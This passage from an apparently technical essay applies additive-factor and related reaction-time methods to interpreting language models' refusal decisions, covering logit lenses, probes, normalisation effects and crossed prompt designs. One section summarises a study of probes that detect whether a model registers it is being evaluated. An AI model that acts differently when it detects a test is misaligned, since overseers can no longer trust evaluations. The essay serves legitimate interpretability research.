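This test avoids one weakness of the additive-factor method, because it depends on finding differences rather than on failing to find an interaction. Henson also accepts as evidence for separate modules a pattern that does require null results, in which each of two factors affects only one of two measures. In a study by Philippe Pinel and colleagues, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. The distance between the two numbers and the format of the first (digit or word) had additive effects on reaction time. Henson considers that result uninformative about the number of modules.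 But brain scans showed that, roughly, each factor affected a different region, and he agrees with Sternberg that this is evidence for two modules.

Henson's method assumes that the measures are monotonic, which experimenters can't always check. It also doesn't show where the two modules are. Two brain regions might do the same thing to inputs that earlier modules had already processed differently. A reversed association between the regions would then show only that there are at least two modules in or upstream of them. If signals also travel backwards, the modules could be anywhere in the network.

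Mike Page raised another difficulty. In a brain area that maps pitch, neurons at different locations respond most strongly to different pitches. Playing three pitches could produce a reversed association between two locations, even though we might prefer to call the whole map one module. Henson replies that whether the map counts as one module depends on the level of description.

Some of this is easier with language models, because researchers can reach every upstream process, which may not be possible with a brain scan, but Page's difficulty remains. If one direction in activation space responds most to requests about weapons and another to requests about fraud, three kinds of request could easily produce a reversed association between the two directions. We might still want to call both parts of a single process of harm recognition.

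### The dispute over a Stroop simulation

Researchers disagreed about whether a single process can, in practice, produce the same results as two stages. Their dispute concerned a Stroop experiment, in which people named the colours of printed words. The experiment used five levels of colour saturation (how strong or pale the colour was) and three kinds of word, which matched the colour, conflicted with it or were unrelated to it. The effects of saturation and word type were close to additive.

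Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, simulated the task with an existing neural network model and a standard model of decision making. They built some versions with discrete stages and others in which a single stage processed everything continuously and in parallel. They reported that both kinds could produce additive effects and, without any change to their architecture, interactions. In *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), a post on the blog Idiolect, Stafford called inferring stages from additive effects a logical fallacy, because "stages produce additivity" doesn't imply "additivity means stages".

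Sternberg agrees about the logic. His objection, in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, is that the single-process simulation didn't produce additive effects in the first place. He calculated how much the simulated response time differed between kinds of word, in arbitrary units:

| Colour saturation | Conflicting word minus unrelated word | Unrelated word minus matching word |
|---|---|---|
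| 0.2 | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.04 |

If the effects were additive, the numbers within each column would be equal. Instead, the largest is 77% above the smallest in the middle column and more than double the smallest in the right-hand one. Stafford and Gurney didn't fit their models to the human data, so it is unclear whether a version that matched people's times would be closer to additivity or further from it.

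Sternberg also finds the single-process model implausible. In that model, a paler colour slows recognition of the word as much as recognition of the colour, a feature he calls locked inputs. Stafford and Gurney had concluded that they couldn't get additive effects without it. But how fast people recognise a word probably depends mainly on its contrast in brightness, which the experimenters had held constant. In a second experiment, people named the colour of a patch while a white word appeared elsewhere. The patch's saturation could hardly have affected how easily they read the word, yet the results were similar.

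Sternberg's argument is stronger, because a counterexample has to show the pattern it is supposed to explain. But Stafford and Gurney's report that discrete stages could produce interactions is still a useful reminder that an interaction doesn't rule out stages.

### Separate processes that interact

Processes that run in parallel cause a different kind of error. Suppose people recognise a word in 200 ms and a colour in 300 ms, both starting at once, and need another 150 ms to respond after both finish. The reaction time is 300 + 150 = 450 ms. Recognising the word could take 100 ms longer without delaying the response. Engineers call this spare time slack.

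If we slow the recognition of the word by 150 ms, the first 100 ms use up the slack, so the reaction time rises by 50 ms. Slowing the recognition of the colour by 60 ms raises the reaction time by 60 ms. If we do both, the word takes 350 ms and the colour takes 360 ms, so the reaction time rises by 60 ms instead of the 110 ms that additivity predicts. The interaction contrast is −50 ms, even though each factor affected a different process.

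This example uses critical-path analysis, a technique for scheduling projects. The critical path is the longest chain of steps from start to finish, and only delays on that chain delay the result. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, applied the technique to reaction times. He proved that when neither of two processes has to wait for the other, lengthening both processes delays the response by the larger of their separate effects. He therefore warned against assuming that interacting factors must affect the same process.

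Even when one process follows another, their effects on response time can interact if something else runs alongside them. In one of Schweickert's examples, process A comes before process C. A can finish 3 units of time late without delaying C, and C can finish 2 units late without delaying the response. Lengthening A by 7 units delays C by 4 and the response by 2. Lengthening C by 6 units delays the response by 4. Lengthening both delays the response by 8 units, rather than the 6 expected if the effects added, because the 2 spare units after C can absorb a delay only once. Schweickert calls the extra 2 units the coupled slack. The coupled slack is zero when all the processes form a single sequence, so their effects add.

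Coupled slack can also help to establish order. Suppose X, Y and Z follow one another on the same path, and an experimenter lengthens all three by large amounts. The total delay then includes the coupled slack between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not between X and Z, so the experimenter can infer that Y is in the middle. This doesn't work in a pure sequence, because every coupled slack is zero.

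Schweickert used the method to reanalyse an experiment in which people responded to two stimuli at once. He found two bottlenecks. People seemed to make only one decision at a time, except perhaps when the response came naturally, and one process took longer when the stimuli conflicted.

The method has two main weaknesses. First, when delays are short, some sequential processes behave just like parallel ones, so the experimenter needs long delays. Second, Schweickert assumed that each process takes a fixed time, but real durations vary. When they do, the later of two finishing times is usually greater, on average, than either process's average finishing time. For example, if two parallel processes each independently take either 100 or 200 ms with equal probability, each averages 150 ms, but the later finishing time averages 175 ms.

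### Telling serial from parallel processing

Schweickert notes James Townsend's earlier point that we generally can't tell whether processes ran in series or in parallel if we know only when they finish. Townsend and colleagues later developed systems factorial technology, a set of tests that distinguish the two by varying how hard each process is and comparing whole distributions of reaction times.

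The simplest version has two processes, each of which the experimenter can make fast or slow. Let S(t) be the share of trials on which the person has not yet responded by time t. The tests apply the usual interaction contrast to S at every moment:

S22(t) − S21(t) − S12(t) + S11(t)

Level 2 is the slow level of each factor. The area under the resulting curve equals the interaction contrast for the means. Suppose that each process takes 100 ms when fast and 150 ms when slow:

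| Arrangement | Both fast, one slow, both slow (mean ms) | Contrast of means (ms) | Contrast of S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, both needed | 200, 250, 300 | 0 | Negative, then equally positive |
| In parallel, both needed | 100, 150, 150 | −50 | Negative |
| In parallel, the first to finish is enough | 100, 100, 150 | +50 | Positive |
| Only one runs, each on half the trials | 100, 125, 150 | 0 | Zero throughout |

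The sequence and the alternate pathways both have additive means, but their curves differ. In the sequence, only people in the fastest condition have responded between 200 and 250 ms, so the contrast is −1. Between 250 and 300 ms, only those in the slowest condition have not responded, so it is +1. The tests also cover coactive processing, in which two channels feed a shared total. Its curve typically has a small negative dip and then a larger positive peak, so the contrast of means is positive.

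These predictions require the slow level of a factor to shift the whole distribution of its process's durations towards longer times, not just the average. The standard versions also assume that the durations of the two processes vary independently and that each factor affects only one process.

Selective influence is less simple than it sounds when processes vary from trial to trial. The mathematical psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov gave it a formal definition in 2003. Let A and B be measurements of the two processes. Factors F and G influence them selectively if there is some source of random variation, R, such that:

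A = f(F, R) and B = g(G, R)

The distribution of R must not depend on either factor. If we hold fixed everything that varies by chance, F can affect only A and G can affect only B. A and B can still be correlated, because the same chance events can affect both.

This is stricter than requiring A to have the same distribution at every level of G. Suppose we record two yes-or-no measurements, A and B, from a language model, such as whether a probe detects harm and whether the model refuses. Each is "yes" half the time in all four conditions of an experiment, so neither measurement's distribution changes with the other's factor. The two always agree in three conditions and always disagree in the fourth, where both factors are at level 2. But for any fixed R, the three agreements imply that A at level 2 must equal B at level 2. The fourth condition contradicts this, so selective influence fails.

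Means can be additive even when this stricter definition isn't met, as long as F doesn't change the average duration of B and G doesn't change the average duration of A. The stricter definition matters when researchers compare distributions or record both processes on the same trial.

### What additive effects still support

Sternberg argues that the stage model's most important conclusion, that the two processes are separately modifiable, also holds under the model's established rivals. In cascades, other overlapping models and alternate pathways, additivity still comes from two distinct processes and factors that each influence only one of them. The rivals do weaken the case that one process finishes before the other starts.

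Trisha Van Zandt and Roger Ratcliff objected that additive effects are evidence for a serial arrangement only if we assume selective influence. Sternberg replied that the experiment tests the serial arrangement and selective influence together, so neither needs independent evidence.

Henson would not infer two modules from additive effects on one measure, and his single-module example shows that this inference can fail. But he and Sternberg both accept selective effects on two separate measures as evidence for two modules, and Henson grants that scientists usually treat patterns of data as more or less compelling. It is reasonable to conclude that large additive effects across several levels of each factor make two separately modifiable processes more likely, and that a second measure makes the case much stronger.

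Other conclusions do require the processes to run in sequence. One is that factors that interact must share a process. Another is that a factor's effect on reaction time equals the amount by which it lengthened its process. That was not true in the example with parallel branches, where slowing word recognition by 150 ms added only 50 ms, or in the alternate-pathways example, where slowing a route by 100 ms added 50 ms to the average. Even a sequence may have more than one boundary between two processes, since a person who alternates between them several times would produce the same additive times as one who finishes the first before starting the second.

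Separate modifiability is enough to answer some practical questions about refusal. If harm recognition and the decision to refuse are separately modifiable, a developer might be able to make a model less likely to refuse without making it worse at recognising harm. But to claim that the model first recognises harm and then decides whether to refuse, a researcher would also need evidence that the two happen in that order.

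## Choosing a measure when there is no reaction time

An ordinary transformer takes as long over a hard decision as over an easy one, because it runs every layer for every token. A 32-layer model runs all 32 layers whether the next word is obvious or the request is on the border between answering and refusing. Sternberg's method relies on factors that make a process take longer, which can't happen within a single pass. Researchers therefore have to measure something else, and they need to know how different processes combine to produce it.

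### Five substitutes

The simplest substitute for reaction time is the output logit difference, such as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure". It equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so it measures how strongly the whole forward pass favours one opening over the other. It is a composite measure and gives no information about when anything happened during the pass. It also misses refusals that open with other words.

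To get something more like a time, researchers decode the model's intermediate states. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats the vector at layer l as if it were the final one:

logits at layer l = output matrix × normalised vector at layer l

We can then record the first layer at which an answer leads, or the layer after which it stays in the lead. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that this assumes the remaining layers add nothing. The tuned lens instead uses a small translator, trained at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it estimates what the state will become.

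Probe scores by layer measure how readable a property is at each depth. Probes can detect harmfulness at earlier layers than those where a lens first shows a word for it or a refusal.

In models that reuse a block of layers, we can count loops, provided that the number varies with the input. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained small image-recognition networks with up to five recurrent steps and a penalty for using later ones. The networks relied more on later steps when part of an image was hidden. Their step counts had a correlation of 0.299 with human reaction times, or 0.258 after controlling for how difficult the image was. But the count was an average of the step numbers, weighted by how much each step contributed to the answer, so it measured reliance on later steps and not time saved by stopping early. (Researchers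 have also run a loop-count experiment on refusal.)

The length of written reasoning is the only one of the five measures that always corresponds to extra running time, because every token needs another pass through the model. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average length rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. But length had almost no correlation with the efficiency of the reasoning (r = −0.05), and the model that wrote the most was not the most accurate. *LLM Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure that depends less on wordiness, which is the area above the curve of accuracy against tokens used. A problem counts as hard if accuracy climbs slowly as the model uses more tokens. Neither measure solves Donders' problem, because a model that writes more may have added a step instead of spending longer on an existing one.

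### Whether harder problems use more layers

If the layer at which an answer appears worked like a reaction time, answers to harder problems should appear in later layers. The evidence is mixed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the depth of computation didn't grow with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found similar depth for everyday language tasks, school maths and contest maths.

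Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly, using short family stories that required the model to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to work out, for example, that Juan is Kenneth's grandson. In a few of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answers to easier stories began to emerge several layers earlier. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues also found, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), that function words such as "the" appeared at earlier layers than nouns and verbs.

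A factor could therefore make a decision harder without changing the layer at which the answer appears. It might only lower the final logit difference or cause more errors. So the factor may have affected the process even if an experiment finds no change in that layer.

### Predicting people from a forward pass

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) make the most direct comparison with human processing, in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They tested 18 language models and two vision models in six domains: recalling capital cities, choosing between two candidate capitals, classifying animals, judging gender from context, judging whether arguments are valid, and recognising distorted images. Many items had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for the capital of Illinois, or "fish" instead of "mammal" for a whale.

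At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. They derived two main measures from these differences. "Time to decision" is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. (The printed formula takes a maximum instead of a minimum, so it would always return the last layer.) "Change of mind" is the wrong answer's largest lead minus any lead it still has at the last layer. If the differences over five layers were −0.5, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the time to decision would be layer 4 and the change of mind would be 2.

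Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind didn't follow this pattern for gender or arguments. On questions about capitals, GPT-2 favoured the tempting wrong city throughout its layers, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and the true capital later, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the true capital throughout.

Hu and colleagues then tried to predict people's accuracy and response times on the same tasks, and for some tasks also their mouse movements or backspace presses. They left out the gender task because they had no human data for it. Their baseline already included the model's uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer at the final layer. Adding one measure from the course of the forward pass often improved the prediction, even when the baseline came from a middle layer. The gain varied with the model,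 the task and the human measure, and for many combinations of these the added measure explained almost no variance. The intermediate layers therefore contain information that the output lacks, but no single layer measure stands out as the model's reaction time.

### Why a correlation with human time does not make depth a duration

A vision study reports a much larger correlation. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people and a model three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object. The task was to pick the odd one out. For each trial they found the solution layer, the earliest of 24 layers from which the model's choice was correct and stayed correct. The solution layer correlated with human reaction time at r = 0.796, and people took about 31 ms longer for each additional layer.

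That correlation comes from averages over many trials, and averaging removes most of the scatter. The reported statistics imply 19 data points. The correlation was 0.159 after controlling for the model's confidence. This figure seems to come from more than a thousand individual trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the first, but it suggests that the solution layer adds only a little to what confidence already predicts. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match may reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared way of solving the task. A blurry photograph, for example, could slow people down and delay the model's answer for unrelated reasons.

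Even a perfect correlation would not make layers a measure of time. A person who has decided can respond, but a model that has settled on an answer at layer 10 still runs every remaining layer. The figure of 31 ms per layer is the slope of a fitted line, and it doesn't establish that layers 5 to 6 and layers 20 to 21 cover equal amounts of processing, which an interaction contrast assumes. If the true relation between layers and time is curved, two factors with additive effects on human reaction time could interact when measured in layers.

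Kuribayashi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like*, reports that earlier layers best match quick measures of reading, such as how long the eye rests on a word, and later layers match slower ones, such as a brain response called the N400. This supports the idea that models and people process language in a similar order, but it doesn't show that layers are equal units of processing.

The result also depends on how we reduce a curve over layers to one number. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tried to predict reading times for about 82,000 words using ten models. The layer at which the top prediction became final didn't help, nor did the layer of the largest change or the layer at which the word's probability settled. What helped was the average depth of all the changes in the word's log-probability, with larger changes given more weight:

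D = Σ (depth of step × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

The improvement was real but small, about 2% of that from knowing how unexpected each word was. It disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, a control that any claim about depth should include. It also varied so much between sets of texts that the average improvement was indistinguishable from zero when they treated those sets as a sample.

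Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, calculates a "timestep" for each word at each layer. The timestep is a number in the equation that updates the model's memory, and a larger one doesn't make the computer run for longer. Still, *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that it predicts how long people take to read a word, even after controlling for how unexpected the word is.

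### Do contributions add in the residual stream?

The logit difference at least seems to have a simple combination rule, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If w is the difference between the output vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure", then:

logit difference = w · (starting vector + sum of all layer outputs) / s

Here s is the normaliser, which measures the size of the whole sum. This leaves out some fixed rescaling. For any single prompt, we can look up s and divide the result exactly into contributions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for two models, and the contributions add up to each model's actual preference with an average error below 0.05 logits.

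Stage inference compares different prompts, though, and s varies between prompts. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) explains that each component adds separately to the numerator, but all of them jointly determine the denominator, s. Suppose the numerator is 2 with neither factor present, 4 with either one alone and 6 with both, so that the effects add exactly. If s is 2 in the first three conditions and 3 in the last, the logit differences are 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the interaction contrast is −1.

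In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured each attention head's contribution in GPT-2 Small in two ways. They first calculated it with s held fixed, then subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation and let s change. The two results differed by 49% of the true effect on average. They also retrained the model to work without normalisation, which reduced the gap to zero and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Such a model would be ideal for testing additivity, but so far they have retrained only the GPT-2 family, which predates chat assistants and was not trained to refuse.

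The other difficulty is that later layers respond to earlier ones, so although the layers' outputs still sum, changing one output also changes the later ones. When researchers remove an attention head, later components often make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the final normalisation alone could restore about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers partly undo what the layer before them added, even in models trained with other forms of normalisation.

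For refusal, this means that two separate processes needn't have additive effects. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change that accompanied refusal, so harm recognition may affect the output mainly through whatever process reads it. Let r(F) be the amount of harm the model registers, which depends on the request, and let G be the system prompt. There are at least two ways in which G could affect the decision alone:

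G changes how much harm is needed: logit difference = r(F) − c(G)

G changes how strongly the model reacts to harm: logit difference = k(G) × r(F)

The effects add under the subtraction rule. Under the multiplication rule, if r is 1 or 3 and k is 1 or 2, the logit differences are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The contrast is then 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, even though each factor affects only one process. An experimenter who expects the multiplication rule should test for equal ratios instead.

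### The same data on two scales

Many studies of refusal report probabilities or refusal rates instead of logits. The choice of scale can decide whether there is an interaction. Here is an invented example, in which the logit is the log-odds of refusing, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)):

| | Refusal logit | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, permissive system prompt | −4 | 0.018 |
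| Harmful request, permissive system prompt | 1 | 0.731 |
| Harmless request, strict system prompt | −2 | 0.119 |
| Harmful request, strict system prompt | 3 | 0.953 |

In logits, the strict prompt adds 2 whether or not the request is harmful, so the contrast is 3 − (−2) − 1 + (−4) = 0. In probabilities, the strict prompt adds 0.101 for harmless requests and 0.222 for harmful ones, so the contrast is 0.120. Someone who looked at probabilities might conclude that the system prompt changes how the model recognises harm.

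The probability contrast can even change sign. If we add 3 to every logit, as might happen in a model that refuses more readily, the logit contrast is still 0 but the probability contrast is −0.447. This happens because probabilities can't exceed 1, and the refusal probabilities for harmful requests are already close to 1.

Transforming reaction times can also change whether two effects are additive. Hu and colleagues took logarithms of their reaction times, which is reasonable for prediction but would matter in a test of additivity. In the earlier example, smudging the digits added 50 ms under both instructions. That is a 12.5% increase from 400 ms but only a 10% increase from 500 ms, so the effects interact slightly on a log scale.

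Logits are the better default because contributions add on that scale, apart from the effect of the normaliser. But this justification is weaker than the one for reaction time, where the durations of successive stages must add up to the total. It makes sense to report results on both scales and to trust an interaction more if it appears on both. Crossover interactions are safer still, because no order-preserving change of scale can remove them. An example would be a strict prompt that raised refusals of harmful requests and lowered refusals of harmless ones.

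### Is a transformer a cascade?

A transformer looks more like McClelland's cascade than like the other psychological models, since its later layers can start work on partial results. But in a cascade, all the processes run continuously and the person responds when the output reaches a threshold. In a transformer, each layer runs once per token, after the layer below it, and the model produces an output after the last layer. This is more like a person who must answer at a fixed deadline, so the measure is how far the output has developed by a given layer rather than how long it took.

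That weakens the case for expecting additivity. In the previous section's two-process cascade, the interaction in response times was only about 3% of either effect. If we stop that cascade at 250 ms and read its output, slowing one process lowers the output by 0.115 and the contrast is 0.014, or 12% of that effect. If we stop it at 500 ms, the contrast is −0.008, or 15% of the effect at that time. The contrast's size and sign both depend on when we stop. A real model could be more or less additive than this, but we can't infer that a transformer's logits will be nearly additive from the fact that a cascade's response times are.

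Early layers may also resemble a cascade more closely than late ones do. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions of later layers changed a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although the skipped layer still mattered for the output. The early layers thus build on one another, while many of the late ones seem to adjust a shared total fairly independently. Factors that act on different late layers might therefore have more nearly additive effects on the logits.

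### Matching the measure to the claim

A layer number from intermediate decoding is easy to over-interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced most of those early predictions. If refusals begin with a common word such as "I", that word could lead early for that reason alone. When a model classified reviews as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer, which looks like a default rather than an early decision.

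An answer may also appear because the model has worked out what kind of answer is needed. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so the model can't have chosen between them there. An answer that ranks first in the middle layers can also be overtaken later. Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers ranked the right answer first for up to half of the hardest stories, but this fell to only 10% at the end, perhaps because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained to expect.

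The two lenses fail in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens can miss information because a middle layer may store it in a form that the output matrix can't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. The tuned lens can make an answer seem to arrive too early, because it is trained to predict what later layers will do. Riccio and Maturo report that the tuned lens's developers later described the released versions as severely undertrained.

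Decoding can still locate a change between stages correctly. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which a model stops gathering possible answers and starts choosing among them. They then inserted the model's state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the state was inserted before roughly the estimated layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted after.

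A probe's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two factors that each make harm easier to detect will seem to interact once the probe is nearly perfect. Using a graded score for each prompt avoids some of this. But if most of the harmful prompts used to train the probe were in English, its score may also respond to language, which would make language appear to change harm recognition. Layer numbers have a ceiling too. If each of two factors delays an answer from layer 20 to layer 27 in a 32-layer model, both together can't delay it to layer 34, so the contrast will be at least 2 layers below zero.

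| Claim | Most suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors have separate effects on refusal | Logit difference, with probabilities alongside | The scale or the normaliser creates or hides an interaction |
| The model has registered harm by a given layer | Graded probe score on new kinds of prompt | The model doesn't use what the probe reads |
| The answer is settled by a given layer | Layer after which the answer keeps its lead, under both lenses | A common word or default answer leads for other reasons |
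| A decision needs more computation | Loops actually run, or tokens of reasoning | The model is wordy, or has added a step |
| Recognition and the decision can change separately | Probe score for harm, and the score at which the model is equally likely to refuse or answer | The probe also responds to the factor meant to affect only the decision |

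## Crossing two prompt factors and testing their interaction layer by layer

Applying the additive-factor method to a language model requires two factors that should act on different processes, and prompts that cover every combination of them. For example, whether a request is harmful should affect harm recognition, while whether it asks for a numbered list or a paragraph should affect how the model plans the form of its reply. If those processes are separate, changing the format shouldn't change how much harmfulness increases the model's tendency to refuse.

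### Writing the four prompts

Here is one invented set of prompts:

| | Paragraph | List |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Explain how to read a doctor's signature. Answer as a paragraph. | Explain how to read a doctor's signature. Answer as a list. |
| Harmful | Explain how to forge a doctor's signature. Answer as a paragraph. | Explain how to forge a doctor's signature. Answer as a list. |

One word changes the harmfulness and another changes the format. All four prompts should have the same number of tokens and end with the same tokens, so that the last position is comparable across them. The researcher writes many sets of four on different topics.

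The order of the two factors matters because a transformer computes each position using only that token and the ones before it. In these prompts the format instruction comes after the request, so it can't affect anything the model computes at the word "forge". The interaction at that position is therefore exactly zero, even if the model combines the two factors later. Only positions after both factors can show whether it does.

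*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe can track the wrong factor when two factors vary together. Researchers who train probes to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested usually take the test prompts from benchmarks, which have rigid formats such as multiple choice, and the ordinary prompts from casual chats. Devbunova trained a probe on this contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the casually worded test prompts. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the benchmark template. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

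The results depended heavily on how Devbunova prepared the prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat prompts 113, so Devbunova sampled chat prompts to match the benchmark's distribution of lengths. The rewriting model had also filled in answers to some requests. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the first probe classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

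Crossing the factors helps only if the prompts in each cell represent that combination of factors well. All the casual test prompts came from one collection of dialogues and all the casual ordinary prompts from another, so the second probe may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. A study of refusal would have the same problem if it took harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from chat logs.

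### Computing the contrast at each layer

The next step is to run all four prompts and record a score at every layer and position. For this example, the score is how far the residual stream at the last prompt token lies along the refusal direction, the direction in which refused and answered requests differ. The difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" would be a poor score here, because asking for a list changes how a helpful reply begins.

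The researcher computes the interaction contrast separately for each set of four prompts, then averages over sets. The spread of the contrasts across sets gives the standard error. These constructed numbers show average scores at three depths in an imaginary 32-layer model:

| | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, paragraph | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, list | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
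| Harmful, paragraph | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Harmful, list | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

At layer 14, harmfulness adds 2.0 to the score when the request is for a paragraph and 2.1 when it is for a list, so the effects of harmfulness and format are nearly additive. At layer 24, harmfulness adds 6.0 for a paragraph and 4.0 for a list. Something between those layers makes the effect of harmfulness depend on the format.

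The zero interaction at layer 6 is much less informative than the one at layer 14. Neither factor has much effect on the score at layer 6, and a factor with no effect can't interact with anything. Additivity is informative only at layers where both factors have already changed the score.

### What the first interaction shows

Suppose a finer analysis first finds an interaction at layer 20. Unless the scale of the score created the interaction, some computation at or before layer 20 must have depended on both factors. That computation might be the decision to refuse, or it might be something minor. For example, the weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must sum to one, so attending more to the word "list" means attending less to "forge". The factors could also have been combined in an earlier layer, at another token position or along a direction the score doesn't measure.

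An experiment by Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, shows how far an interaction can be from a decision. Shu gave GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two. The factors were the two colours. To avoid depending on a single direction, Shu calculated the interaction for the whole activation vector, as a share of all the effects:

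interaction share = |I|² / (|A|² + |B|² + |I|²)

A and B are the vectors for the main effects of the two colours, I is the vector for their interaction, and |I|² is its squared length. The interaction's average share was 9% to 22% at an early layer and 49% to 82% at a middle layer, depending on the model. In a comparison task about grammatical number, the share stayed below 10% at all three depths that Shu sampled.

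The correct answer to a question about Lina depends only on her colour, so the model doesn't need to combine the two colours. But 82% to 94% of the interaction was the same whichever person the question named. In a version with both colours and shapes, the two colours interacted about as strongly when the question was about shape, and the two shapes about as strongly when it was about colour. The models seem to register something like whether the two colours or two shapes match, even when the question doesn't require it. Treating the first interaction as the decision would therefore have identified the wrong process.

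An interaction can also disappear, as it did in an experiment by John Kounios that Sternberg describes. Thirty-six people listened to lists of words while electrodes on their scalps recorded voltages. The two factors were how closely a word was related in meaning to the word before it, and how often people had already heard that earlier word. Voltages from different sources in the brain add up at the scalp, much as layer outputs add up in the residual stream. Between 400 and 600 ms after the word began, the interaction contrast was −0.8 microvolts, with a standard error of 0.3. Between 600 and 800 ms it was 0.01, although each factor's own effect was at least as large as before. Perhaps a third process that both factors affected had finished by then.

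In a transformer, the trace of such a process would last longer, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers write unless later layers cancel it. An interaction that arises at layer 12 may still be visible at layer 24, so it makes sense to compute the contrast for each layer's own output as well as for the residual stream.

### Whether persona and task add

Xu's study comes closest to using this design on chat models. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, crossed a persona with a task, as in "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person" and the baseline task was to give advice about a difficult decision. Each combination of persona and task therefore gives four prompts. Let h(X,Y) be the residual-stream vector when the prompt contains both persona X and task Y, and let B stand for a baseline. If the effects add, then:

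h(X,Y) = h(X,B) + h(B,Y) − h(B,B)

Xu calculated the right-hand side, put it in place of the model's real vector at one layer and position, and let the model continue. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities for the next ten tokens don't change and grows as they move away from normal. Xu treats a divergence below about 0.1 as nearly no change. The first experiment used 12 combinations of four personas and three tasks. These are the median divergences at the last prompt token:

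| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0004 (layer 6) | 0.033 (layer 10) | 0.371 (layer 14) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.022 (layer 7) | 0.026 (layer 11) | 0.065 (layer 15) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.031 (layer 9) | 0.030 (layer 14) | 0.074 (layer 20) |

In Gemma, the divergence reached 1.371 at layer 18. It grew more slowly at the first two generated tokens, where it was only 0.049 and 0.060 at layer 14. Xu repeated the experiment on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model with 48 combinations of eight longer personas and six tasks, and the divergence again rose with depth. At the last prompt token, Gemma's median rose from 0.072 at layer 10 to 0.518 at layer 18. Xu concludes that, near the start of the answer, persona and task combine almost additively in the early and middle layers.

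The early divergence may also be low because the vector at that site doesn't matter yet. The last token is the same in all four prompts, and by layer 6 the model may have copied very little about the persona or the task into it. The four vectors would then be nearly identical, and almost any combination of them would work as a substitute. Later layers could also still fetch the persona from earlier positions through attention, because the substitution doesn't change those positions. On this account, the divergence rises with depth because errors at the last token become harder to correct, even if the interaction doesn't grow.

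Some of Xu's other results make this worry more serious. In one test, Gemma wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations, and Xu counted the answers that contained at least one term typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. The interventions were at layer 14:

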